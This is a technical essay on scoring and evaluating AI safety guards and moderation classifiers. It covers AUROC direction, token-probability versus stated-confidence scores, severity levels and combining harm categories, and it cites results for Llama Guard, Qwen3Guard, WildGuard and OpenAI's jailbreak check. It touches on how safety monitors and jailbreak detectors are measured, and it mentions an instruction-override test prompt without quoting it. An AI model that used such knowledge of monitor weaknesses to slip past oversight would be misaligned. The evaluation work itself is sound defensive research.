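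Software that extracts confidence from language models can easily cause this mistake. *llm-structured-confidence*, a Python library, finds a chosen field in a model's output and computes a probability for the text in it. In its example, a model puts a message about morning yoga in the category "health and wellness" with a probability of 0.8451. If the field held a guard's verdict, the library would return the probability of "safe" for some items and of "unsafe" for others. By contrast, *Prompt Guard 2*, another any-guardrail page, defines the score as the probability of the malicious class, whichever class the model predicts.

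Verdict confidence can still help decide which prompts to review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a guard for Bangla prompts that refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, the guard sends the prompt for review if its uncertainty, one minus the probability of the most likely label, is at least 0.45. An AUROC for detecting unsafe prompts should use only the probability of "unsafe".

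### Recovering the unsafe score

If the verdict is available, the conversion is simple. Keep the confidence c when the verdict is "unsafe" and use 1 − c when it is "safe":

$$p = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the verdict is "unsafe"} \\ 1 - c & \text{if the verdict is "safe"} \end{cases}$$

This restores all nine of Guard A's original scores and its AUROC of 0.825. Chu and colleagues used the same rule to get the continuous scores they needed for AUPRC.

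The evaluator has to know which label the confidence belongs to. Suppose Guard A runs at a threshold of 0.7, so the item with p = 0.60 passes as safe. If the tool reports the probability of the verdict, it gives 0.40, and the conversion correctly returns 0.60. But if it reports the probability of the more likely label, it gives 0.60, and the conversion wrongly returns 0.40.

The rule also assumes that the two label probabilities add up to 1. If a model puts 0.45 on "safe", 0.05 on "unsafe" and the rest on other tokens, the rule gives an unsafe score of 0.55, although the model gave "safe" nine times the probability of "unsafe".

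A third label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", causes a similar problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) scores Qwen3Guard both by the probability of "unsafe" alone and by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "controversial". A "safe" verdict with 0.70 confidence gives a combined score of 0.30, but the probability of "unsafe" alone could be anything from 0 to 0.30. For a "controversial" verdict, the confidence doesn't determine either score. The evaluator therefore needs the probabilities of all three labels.

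### Asking whether the guard was right

Verdict confidence is a natural score for predicting whether the guard's verdict was correct. The positive class is then the correct verdicts, not the unsafe items. Guard A is right about seven of the nine items, and its confidence in each of the two wrong verdicts is 0.70. The 14 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict give 9 credits, for an AUROC of 0.64. The same nine confidences gave an AUROC of 0.50 for separating unsafe items from safe ones.

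*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, 2026) reports AUROCs of this second kind. It considers services where privacy rules prevent people from reading users' messages. A separate correctness model receives the message and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. This model is trained on twelve public datasets and tested on a thirteenth, with each dataset taking a turn as the test set. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for the task, gave the best ranking results.

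| Guard | Accuracy of the guard | AUROC for "was the guard right?" with Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.693 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.583 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.679 | 0.732 |

A baseline that treats every guard verdict as correct gives each one a probability of 1, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.500. Phi-4 does clearly better. Phi-4 supplies the score and correct verdicts are the positive class, so the 0.781 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard measures how well Phi-4's score separates that guard's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, not how well the guard detects unsafe content. This is how Granite Guardian's row can have a higher AUROC than Qwen3Guard's even though Granite Guardian has the lowest accuracy of the three guards.

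The two kinds of AUROC are also undefined in different cases. HarmBench, one of the thirteen datasets, contains only harmful prompts, so it has no AUROC for unsafe against safe. It has one for right against wrong if the guard catches some prompts and misses others. Faulkner and colleagues leave out datasets on which a guard is always right or always wrong.

This makes their averages somewhat hard to interpret. On a dataset of only harmful prompts, every "unsafe" verdict is right and every "safe" verdict is wrong. A correctness model that trusted "unsafe" verdicts more than "safe" ones would therefore get an AUROC of 1 on that dataset, and 0 on a dataset of only harmless prompts. Part of the AUROC in the table may come from favoring one verdict in this way, but we can't tell how much from the averages alone.

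Some AUROCs don't use reference labels. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) tests whether the internal states of models that process images and text predict the models' own verdicts, with "safe" as the positive class, so the AUROC could be 1 even if a model were wrong about every input.

### Checking the direction before the test

A quick way to catch both mistakes is to score a few items whose labels nobody would dispute. The usage example in Meta's *Prompt Guard* does this with a harmless "Hello, world!", which gets a jailbreak score of 0.001, and a prompt that tells the model to ignore its instructions. The pattern of high and low values shows what the number measures:

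| What the number measures | Obviously unsafe items | Obviously safe items |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe score | high | low |
| Safety | low | high |
| Verdict confidence | high | high |

It helps to include several items of each kind, in case the guard gets one wrong. The range of the scores is also informative. When two labels have probabilities that add up to 1, the more likely label always has at least 0.5, so verdict confidence never falls below 0.5. If many of the verdicts are "safe" but no score is below 0.5, the scores may be verdict confidence rather than the probability of "unsafe".

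Another check computes AUROC with the guard's own verdicts in place of the reference labels. If the guard reaches its verdicts by applying one threshold to the score, every flagged item outscores every passed item, so the AUROC should be 1. A reversed score gives 0, and Guard A's verdict confidence gives 0.50. This check works on unlabeled data, but not for guards that combine the score with other rules.

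The evaluator should then fix and record the direction before computing any AUROC on the test set. Each result in any-guardrail's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* has a field for this, with entries such as "injection=positive".

An area well below 0.5 is a good reason to go back and check the direction, but it doesn't prove that the score is reversed. It may be chance. For random scores without ties, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

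$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With ten items in each class, this standard deviation is about 0.13. Gautam and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.390 (95% confidence interval 0.180 to 0.635) from ten runs of an ordinary model and ten of its altered copy, using Petri's grade for bizarre behavior. For the other two model sizes, the same grade gave 0.830 and 0.540. The most likely explanation is that this grade has little to do with the difference between the models. With 1,000 items in each class, the standard deviation would be 0.013, and chance could not plausibly explain an AUROC of 0.39.

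A guard with a correctly oriented score may still get an AUROC far below 0.5 because it ranks the items badly. This could happen to a guard that relies on alarming words if the safe prompts in the test set sound alarming and the unsafe ones are attacks disguised as ordinary requests. Changing the sign of the score would hide this failure and produce a score that fails on ordinary prompts.

### Why automatic direction flatters weak guards

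Some software tries to avoid the problem by choosing the direction itself. The simplest rule is to report the larger of A and 1 − A, which is the same as

$$\tfrac12 + \bigl|A - \tfrac12\bigr|$$

This can never be below 0.5. A guard with random scores should get about 0.5 on average, with some results above and some below. The rule turns each result below 0.5 into one above it, so the average rises. If the AUROC is roughly normally distributed, the average becomes about 0.5 + 0.8σ:

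| Items in each class | Standard deviation σ for random scores | Average reported area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.51 |

A slightly better guard, with a true AUROC of 0.55, would also average about 0.61 with ten items in each class, so the rule nearly removes the difference between the two guards. A guard with a true AUROC of 0.90 almost never scores below 0.5, so it gains almost nothing. The bias therefore makes weak guards look closer to strong ones. This bias could matter even in a large test if the evaluator chooses the direction separately for each harm category, because some categories may have only a few items.

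By default, the R package pROC compares the median scores of the two groups and sets the direction so that the group with the higher median is the one that should score higher. pROC's *Build a ROC curve* advises users to set the direction themselves whenever they resample or randomize the data, because the curves will otherwise be "biased towards higher AUC values". Its *Frequently asked questions* gives the same advice to users who wonder why randomized data produce an average area above 0.5. Because the default direction depends on the medians and not on the area, the result won't always match the larger of A and 1 − A.

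Automatic direction can also hide a labeling mistake. In one of pROC's examples, the user swaps the two groups and gets the same area. With a fixed direction, the swap gives an area below 0.5, which would alert the user.

Such swaps are easy to make because pROC, by default, treats the label that comes first alphabetically as the negative class. This works for "safe" and "unsafe", but it makes "harmful" the negative class when the labels are "harmful" and "unharmful", which one of NVIDIA's parsing functions returns. Evaluators should therefore set both the order of the labels (`levels`) and the direction. With the safe label first and a score for the unsafe class, the correct setting is `direction="<"`, which means that the negative class should have the lower scores.

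## What the numbers from different guards mean

Even when a higher score points to the unsafe class for both guards, a score of 0.8 can mean different things. It may be the probability that the model's next word is "unsafe", a number the model wrote when a prompt asked how sure it was, or a grade for how bad the content is. AUROC ignores the scale, so the difference in range between a grade from 0 to 7 and a probability doesn't matter by itself. But the order of the items depends on what the score measures, and the number of ties depends on how many values the score can take.

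| Confidence source | What it measures | Distinct values | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | how likely the model is to output the unsafe label | practically unlimited | the unsafe label's share of the two label probabilities |
| Classifier head | the classifier's probability for the unsafe class or for each harm category | practically unlimited | the unsafe class, or a combination of the categories |
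| Stated confidence | what the model writes about its own verdict | often ten or so | the number and the verdict together, once the direction is known |
| Severity level | how strongly the content matches a harm definition | three to eight in the examples below | the level, combined across categories |
| Bare verdict | the side of the guard's cut-off on which the item falls | two | 1 for unsafe, 0 for safe |

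Software can hide these differences. Every guard in the any-guardrail library returns the same kind of object with an optional `score` field. According to the library's *Types* page, this lets developers swap guards without changing their code. But the new guard's `score` may measure something else.

### Token scores

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" therefore gives both words a probability, whichever one it outputs. There are at least three ways to turn these probabilities into an unsafe score.

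The usual one is the two-label softmax. It takes the model's raw scores for the two label tokens (the logits, $z_u$ for "unsafe" and $z_s$ for "safe") and ignores all the others:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{p_u}{p_u+p_s}$$

This is the normalized probability from the section on computing the area.

Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe a second formula, which they developed for IBM's guards of that name. These guards answer "Yes" if the content is harmful and "No" if it isn't. The same answer can correspond to several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front. Padhi and colleagues take the 20 most probable tokens, convert them to lowercase, strip the spaces, and add up the probabilities of all the tokens that contain "yes" and all those that contain "no":

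$$S_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Yes variants}} P(t), \qquad S_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{No variants}} P(t), \qquad p = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{unsafe}}+S_{\text{safe}}}$$

The third formula uses only the token that the guard outputs. It is the conversion from the last section, with that token's probability as the confidence. Chu and colleagues apply it to TWGuard, their guard for Taiwanese prompts, and to Llama Guard 3, on which they built it:

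$$\hat p = \begin{cases} p_u & \text{if the guard outputs "unsafe"} \\ 1 - p_s & \text{if the guard outputs "safe"} \end{cases}$$

This rule is convenient because it needs only one log-probability per item. The two-label softmax needs the log-probabilities of both labels, and an API that returns only the few most probable tokens may leave out "unsafe" when the model assigns "safe" a very high probability.

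Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 for some item, "unsafe" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.3. The softmax gives 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, and TWGuard's rule gives 1 − 0.6, or 0.40. The summing formula's result depends on the other tokens. If half of their 0.3 belongs to "Unsafe" with a capital letter and the rest to unrelated words, the formula gives 0.25/0.85, or 0.29. If none of them are variants of "safe" or "unsafe", it gives 0.14, the same as the softmax.

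### How the formulas reorder items

These differences would be harmless if one score were always an increasing function of another, but it isn't. Compare the item above with a second one:

| | "safe" | "unsafe" | Other tokens | Two-label softmax | TWGuard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Second item | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The softmax ranks the second item higher, but TWGuard's rule ranks the first higher. If the second item is unsafe and the first is safe, the pair counts as 1 in the AUROC calculation under the softmax and 0 under TWGuard's rule.

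The cause is the probability $r$ that the model gives to tokens other than the two labels. When the verdict is "safe", TWGuard's rule counts all of $r$ toward "unsafe", so its score is higher than the softmax score $p$ by $r(1-p)$. When the verdict is "unsafe", the rule counts $r$ toward "safe", so its score is lower than $p$ by $rp$. Because $r$ varies from item to item, no single rescaling turns one score into the other. In extreme cases, TWGuard's rule can rank a passed item above a flagged one. An item with 0.45 on "safe" and 0.05 on "unsafe" passes with a score of 0.55, while an item with 0.45 on "unsafe" and 0.40 on "safe" is flagged with a score of 0.45.

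The gap between the two scores is never larger than $r$. If a guard has learned to start every answer with a label, $r$ is probably tiny, and the two formulas should nearly agree. But even a tiny $r$ can change the ranking of items whose scores are close together. Suppose one item has probability 0.9990 on "safe" and 0.0001 on "unsafe", and another has 0.9994 and 0.0005. The softmax scores are 0.0001 and 0.0005, but TWGuard's rule gives 0.0010 and 0.0006, which reverses the order. A guard that misses some unsafe items with great confidence will have many pairs with scores this close together near zero.

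$r$ may be much larger when a general-purpose model acts as the guard, since the model might start its answer with "The" or "I". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for content moderators, handles this by placing fixed text before the label, so that the next token should be option (A), which flags the content, or option (B), which doesn't. It then normalizes the two option probabilities and records both P(A), an unsafe score, and the larger of P(A) and P(B), the verdict confidence.

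Temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities sharper or flatter, also affects the formulas differently. A temperature of $T$ divides every logit by $T$, so the log-odds between the two labels become $(z_u - z_s)/T$. This changes the softmax scores but not their order. Hu fitted one temperature for each model and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any predicted label or the order of the confidences. Under TWGuard's rule, changing the temperature also changes $r$ by a different amount for each item, so it can reorder the scores.

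In Padhi and colleagues' formula, the unsafe sum is zero if none of the 20 most probable tokens contains "yes", so all such items tie for the lowest score. Padhi and colleagues note that an evaluator can extend the sum to the whole vocabulary, which would remove these ties. Because the formula matches parts of words, it also counts tokens like "now" and "know" as "No", though these are likely to have low probability in practice. Guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe" need a different matching rule, because "unsafe" contains "safe" and would be counted in the safe sum.

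A label's probability also depends on where the label appears in the output. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard output the label first, but some guards write out their reasoning before it. The label's probability then depends on that reasoning, and Hu reads it at the decision that follows. If the reasoning ends with "so this request is clearly harmful", the label will probably have a probability close to 1, even if the model was uncertain at the start. Most scores may then be near 0 or 1, where rounding causes many ties.

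### Classifier heads and moderation services

Some guards use a classifier head instead of generating text. The head is a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the content into one number per class. With two classes, the head usually applies a softmax, and the unsafe score is the probability of the unsafe class. The formula is the same as for two label tokens, but no probability goes to other tokens, so the problem of $r$ doesn't arise.

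Other heads produce a separate probability for each harm category. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since a message can be both hateful and violent, or neither. The any-guardrail catalogue, *Guardrails*, includes a multilingual classifier with 12 harm categories and describes a hosted moderation service with 13 categories and calibrated scores. That description fits OpenAI's moderation service.

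If a category's scores are calibrated, about 30% of the items that score 0.3 for violence violate the violence policy. Calibration helps with setting a threshold, but AUROC doesn't measure it. It also applies to only one category at a time. An item that scores 0.3 for both violence and hate could have anywhere from a 30% to a 60% chance of violating at least one of the two policies, depending on how often the two harms occur together.

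These scores can take a practically unlimited number of values before rounding. If a service or log file rounds them to two decimal places, at most 101 values remain, and most safe items may share a score of 0.00.

Some moderation services return severity scores instead of probabilities. The same catalogue lists a hosted service that scores the severity of hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence from 0 to 7. Microsoft's Azure filters use severity levels for the same four categories. These scores can be mistaken for confidence scores because both are numbers for named harm categories, but a 6 on this scale does not mean that the service is 6/7 sure.

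### Stated confidence

A model can also write its confidence as text, which may be the only graded score available if the provider hides token probabilities. Hu could not get token probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, and reported only its verdicts and written confidence.

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which includes the jailbreak check described earlier, uses stated confidence in several checks. OpenAI says the model generates only two fields by default, `flagged` and `confidence`. Confidence runs from 0.0 to 1.0, and the developer sets the minimum value that triggers the guard. The model writes this number as part of its answer, so the number may differ from the probability the model assigns to the token `true` or `false` in the `flagged` field.

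The documentation doesn't make clear whether this confidence is an unsafe score or verdict confidence. OpenAI defines it as the confidence score "for the detection" for jailbreaks, "for the validation" in *Custom Prompt Check*, which applies criteria that the developer writes, and "for the assessment" in *Off Topic Prompts*, which checks for messages outside a company's business. The sample output for off-topic messages has `flagged` set to false, a confidence of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.7. If the confidence rose as a message became more off-topic, 0.85 would be enough to trigger the guard, which doesn't fit well with the false flag. The example makes more sense if 0.85 is the model's confidence that the message is on topic. In that case, the library must also check `flagged` before it triggers, or it would block messages that are clearly on topic.

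The example is weak evidence, though, because the samples for all three checks use the same 0.85 and 0.7, so someone may have copied the numbers. In the JavaScript version of the jailbreak documentation, OpenAI recommends starting at 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.8–0.9 if there are too many false positives, and lowering it toward 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. This advice doesn't settle the question either, because it works under both readings as long as the guard only blocks flagged items.

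The choice affects AUROC because the off-topic example would score 0.85 under one reading and 0.15 under the other. An evaluator should read the prompt that defines the field and then run some obvious cases, as described in the last section. Even a clear prompt needs this test, because the model may not follow the definition. The evaluator also has to repeat the test for each underlying model, since the library lets developers choose one.

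If the number turns out to be verdict confidence, the earlier conversion (keep $c$ for "unsafe", use $1-c$ for "safe") may still go wrong. It assumes that the confidence never falls below 0.5, which is true of the more probable of two labels but not of a number on an arbitrary scale. Hu asks for a confidence from 1 to 10 and rescales it to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers "unsafe" for one item and "safe" for another, each time with a confidence of 0.3. The conversion gives the flagged item 0.3 and the passed item 0.7. A signed score avoids this:

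$$s = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if the verdict is "unsafe"} \\ -c & \text{if the verdict is "safe"} \end{cases}$$

When $c$ is above 0, this formula ranks every flagged item above every passed one, with confident "unsafe" verdicts at the top and confident "safe" verdicts at the bottom. If a reported confidence of 0.3 is really the probability that the verdict is right, it contradicts the verdict, and no formula can fix that.

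Ten levels and two verdicts allow at most 20 different scores. A scale from 0.0 to 1.0 looks finer, but a model that writes only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has three levels. OpenAI's results for the jailbreak check, from 4,000 conversations of which half were attacks, suggest heavy ties with some models:

| Model | Precision at 80% recall | At 90% recall | At 95% recall | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
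| gpt-5-mini | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With gpt-5-mini, a single threshold apparently met all three recall targets. With gpt-4.1-mini, precision fell to 0.500 at the last target, the same as flagging everything in a balanced sample. The attacks it missed probably had the same low score as most safe conversations, so no threshold could catch more than about nine in ten attacks without flagging nearly everything. For both models, any threshold low enough to catch attacks also flagged more than 1% of safe conversations.

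The gpt-4.1 row has no such problem. Its scores may be just as coarse, but ties do no harm if almost all of them are between items of the same class. Coarse scores therefore do little harm when the model's verdicts are nearly always right, and more when it makes many mistakes. OpenAI says smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier. For the two mini models in the table, raising the threshold could not have brought the false positive rate down to 1% without missing almost all the attacks.

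### Severity levels

A severity level describes the content, while a probability is the model's estimate of how likely the content is to be harmful. The content filters in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, give each item a severity score of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 for hate, violence, insults, sexual content and misconduct. A 0 means that the content is benign, and a 1 means that it most closely matches the definition of the harm. AWS's *Score definitions* describes the score as "a property of the content itself, not the certainty of the underlying model".

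Probability and severity measure different things. A model might give "you silly man" an insult probability close to 1 but a severity of only 0.2. A message that could be a serious threat or a line from a film might get a threat probability of 0.5 and a much higher severity than the insult.

Whether a probability or a severity score gets the higher AUROC depends on how strictly the annotators labeled the reference data. If they labeled every violation unsafe, however slight, the probability has the advantage. If they labeled only serious violations unsafe, severity should do better, because it ranks mild violations below serious ones. A difference between two guards' AUROCs may therefore reflect the annotators' strictness as well as the guards' quality.

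AWS uses both kinds of number in the same service. Bedrock's filter for personal information returns a confidence score for how certain the model is that, for example, a phone number is present, while its hate filter returns a score for the degree of harm. It would make little sense to take the higher of a 0.9 from the first filter and a 0.4 from the second.

With six values, the ROC curve has at most five operating points between flagging nothing and flagging everything. Ties at the lowest value are usually the main concern. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items of each class, and 700 safe and 50 unsafe items get a severity of 0. These items form 35,000 tied pairs out of a million safe-unsafe pairs. Each tied pair gets half credit, which lowers the maximum AUROC by 0.0175, to 0.9825, even if the guard orders all the other pairs correctly.

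Qwen3Guard's three labels also form a severity scale, as Chu and colleagues describe them. An evaluator computing F1 has to decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe, but AUROC can use all three labels, with "safe" scored as 0, "controversial" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2. The ROC curve then passes through the operating points for both choices, and the only assumption is that "controversial" lies between the other two.

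The catalogue also lists language-model judges that grade text from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10 against criteria the user writes. Those criteria determine whether a grade measures severity, certainty or general quality, so the number of levels alone isn't enough to tell what an evaluator is ranking text by.

### Bare verdicts and empty score fields

Some tools return only a verdict. In any-guardrail, the `score` field stays empty for Llama Guard, WildGuard (a guard from the Allen Institute for AI) and gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI's guard for policies that the user writes). The *WildGuard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard* pages explain that the field is empty because the model outputs a category or a discrete verdict, not a calibrated probability. All three guards' pages report content-safety results as F1 scores and false positive rates at the guard's own cut-off for its verdicts, without AUROC.

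But a model may still have a usable score when the wrapper leaves the field empty. The page *Llama Guard* lists Llama-Guard-3-8B among the models that the wrapper supports. The wrapper checks the generated text for the word "unsafe" and discards the probabilities, but Chu and colleagues read first-token probabilities from the same model and used them to draw a precision-recall curve. Liu and colleagues' calibration results for WildGuard, mentioned in the first section, also required probabilities. The scores don't need to be calibrated for AUROC, which depends only on their order.

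WildGuard writes three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. A token score for prompt classification needs the probability of "yes" in the first answer, and one for response classification needs it in the third. When the wrapper receives a response, it combines the two tasks and fails the item if either the request or the response is harmful. A refusal of a harmful request therefore fails, although a reference label for the response would be "safe". The wrapper keeps the separate answers in its `categories` field, so an evaluator can at least recover the verdict for the response alone.

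The wrapper prompts gpt-oss-safeguard to end its reasoning with VIOLATION or SAFE. The model's weights are public, so one can compute a token score at that last word, though the reasoning complicates this.

If the probabilities aren't available, an evaluator can run the guard several times with some randomness and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. Hu used five generations per item to study how often a model's answers agree. Five runs give six possible values, from 0/5 to 5/5, and take five times the compute of one run. The share estimates how likely the guard is to say "unsafe", as a token score does, but much more coarsely. It adds no information beyond a single verdict for items on which the guard always gives the same answer.

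Otherwise, the only score left is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", with the limits described earlier. Even these values may need cleaning. When the wrappers for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard can't find a verdict in the model's answer, they mark the item unsafe as a precaution and record a `parse_failure`. This is sensible in a live service, but in a test it counts a formatting error as an "unsafe" verdict. The evaluator should count these cases separately. They may be rare. In Hu's benchmark, 2 of 8,388 outputs could not be parsed.

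### From several harm categories to one score

A test set with one label per item, safe or unsafe, needs one score per item. If a guard returns a score for each category, the evaluator has to combine them. The two simplest ways are to take the maximum or the sum. Another is to calculate the probability that at least one category applies, which is easy if the categories are independent:

$$p_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_{k}(1 - p_k)$$

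The choice can change the order:

| | Hate | Violence | Sexual content | Maximum | Sum | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Second item | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The maximum ranks the second item higher, and the other two rules rank the first higher. None of the three is right in general. Harm categories often overlap, so they aren't independent. If the scores are calibrated, the chance that at least one category applies is between the maximum and the sum, which means 0.40 to 1 for the first item and 0.70 to 0.80 for the second.

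The maximum is the most common choice, or at least the easiest to defend, because one serious violation makes an item unsafe. The any-guardrail wrapper for OpenAI's moderation service uses it. But the maximum treats a score of 0.4 for hate and a score of 0.4 for violence as equally serious, although a service may need different cut-offs for different categories. An item that the service flags at 0.3 in one category would then rank below an item that it passes at 0.45 in another. Dividing each score by its category's cut-off before taking the maximum would fix this, if the cut-offs are known.

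The sum has the opposite weakness, since small scores add up. With 13 categories, a harmless message that scores 0.05 in each would total 0.65 and outrank an item that scores 0.60 for violence and zero for everything else. For Bedrock's severity levels, summing over five categories increases the number of possible values from 6 to 26, which reduces ties. But it also gives an item with 0.2 in every category the same total as an item with 1.0 in just one, and few annotators would consider the two equally harmful.

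The maximum also rises with the number of scores that go into it. If a safe text has a 1% chance of a falsely high score in each of 13 independent categories, it has about a 12% chance of at least one. The same happens with long prompts when a classifier splits its input into chunks, as one injection classifier in the any-guardrail catalogue does. With a 1% chance in each of 20 independent chunks, the chance of at least one falsely high score would be about 18%. If the safe prompts in a test set are longer than the unsafe ones, this effect alone could lower the AUROC.

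Some guards produce an overall score themselves, so there is no need to combine category scores. The first token of Llama Guard's answer covers all the categories in its prompt, so its probability applies to a violation of any of them. Granite Guardian has an umbrella definition of harm as well as separate definitions for risks such as violence, profanity and social bias. In the human-annotated part of its training data, annotators labeled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe overall, and also assigned specific categories. The overall score can therefore reflect people's overall judgments of what is unsafe, which no formula for combining separate scores can guarantee.

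When guards use different definitions of unsafe content, an evaluator may end up comparing scores that measure different things. Padhi and colleagues ran Granite Guardian with its umbrella definition, Llama Guard with its full default list, and ShieldGemma, Google's family of guards, with only its "Dangerous Content" policy. ShieldGemma could correctly give a low score to a hateful message that contains nothing dangerous under that policy, and the score could still count as a ranking error because the message's reference label is unsafe. Running ShieldGemma once for each of its policies and taking the maximum score would be a fairer test, though it would multiply the compute required.

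The categories should also match the reference labels. OpenAI's documentation for its jailbreak check lists "Tell me how to make a bomb" as a prompt the check should not flag. The request is harmful but contains no attempt to bypass the model's safety rules, so OpenAI leaves it to the moderation service. On a test set where unsafe means harmful, a perfect jailbreak detector would give that prompt a low score, which would lower its AUROC. Bedrock also scores jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage separately from harmful content. Including those scores in the maximum makes sense if the labels count attacks as unsafe. Otherwise, it moves harmless requests with suspicious wording up the ranking.

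## Experiments that change how the score is obtained

A guard's AUROC can depend on how its score is obtained. To measure how much, an experimenter can keep the model, test items and reference labels fixed and change only the score, so that any difference in the results comes from the score. This design can't show whether the best score for one guard would also be best for another. Changing only the score is also hard, because a different score often requires a different prompt, which can change the verdicts too.

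### Token scores and stated confidence from one model

In October 2025, Chegini and colleagues at Apple published a large experiment of this kind, which tested nine models as guards. Five were general-purpose models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Three write out long reasoning by default: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth was the 8-billion-parameter Llama guard described earlier, which the team had trained on safety examples.

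Four of the nine test sets contain prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and the prompts from WildGuardTest). The other five contain chatbot responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the responses from WildGuardTest).

Each model classified the items twice, once directly and once after reasoning. To turn reasoning off in the three models that reason by default, the team gave them an empty reasoning block. In both modes, it then supplied the answer up to the label and normalized the next-token probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe", which is the two-label softmax from the previous section.

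Chegini and colleagues also compared token scores with stated confidence for QwQ-32B. They used a single prompt that asked for both a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, so neither score benefited from a better prompt. The token score came from the label and the stated score from the number. The table shows recall at 1% FPR, in percent, with averages weighted by test set size.

| Test set | No reasoning: token score | No reasoning: stated confidence | Reasoning: token score | Reasoning: stated confidence |
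|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 39.7 | 4.7 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| ToxicChat | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 54.1 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| BeaverTails | 20.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | 10.6 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 21.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| XSTest | 94.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 42.3 |
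| Average | 30.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

Without reasoning, the token score caught about three times as many unsafe items as stated confidence did. With reasoning, the two averaged almost the same, and stated confidence did better on three of the four prompt sets. The token score's advantage in this experiment therefore comes mostly from the mode without reasoning.

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate can be zero even when the stated scores aren't random. If more than 1% of the safe items share the highest score, any threshold that flags something also flags all of them and exceeds the limit. The only threshold within the limit then flags nothing, which seems to have happened with the two smaller models in OpenAI's jailbreak results.

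The two kinds of score ordered the items similarly. Their Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. This is compatible with the large gap in recall because the correlation covers every item, while the threshold for 1% FPR depends on a handful of safe ones. In a test set with 400 safe items, at most four can be wrongly flagged.

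Chegini and colleagues blame the coarse values of stated confidence. That is plausible, but stated confidence may also rank the wrong items highest. Rounding the token scores to the same few values would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

It also reports no AUROC for stated confidence. The difference in AUROC may have been small, because a tie at the top score can reduce recall at 1% FPR to zero while barely lowering the AUROC. Suppose 60% of unsafe items and 2% of safe items share the top score. Recall at 1% FPR is zero, but the tied pairs make up 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2% of all pairs. Breaking all those ties correctly would raise recall at 1% FPR to at least 60% but add only 0.006 to the AUROC.

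### How the stated number became an unsafe score

The prompt in the paper's appendix defines the number as confidence that the classification is correct, so it is verdict confidence. The paper gives no formula for converting it to an unsafe score.

Chegini and colleagues must have converted the stated confidence scores somehow, because these scores correlate positively with the token scores even on ToxicChat, where most items are safe. Without conversion, confidence in the verdict would be high for most of the safe items, while their token scores would be low.

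The choice of formula could matter for low-confidence answers. One sample answer in the prompt is "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. Using 1 − c for "safe" verdicts would rank it below a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 80, while a signed score would rank it above. The effect is probably small if QwQ-32B rarely gave such low numbers, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a formula.

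The prompt also changed the token scores. With a plainer prompt that didn't ask for confidence, QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% FPR after reasoning was 8.1%, about half the 16.8% in the table. Without reasoning, it was 31.7%, close to the 30.6% in the table. The token score doesn't use the confidence the model states, so the difference must come from the wording of the prompt, perhaps the request for a confidence.

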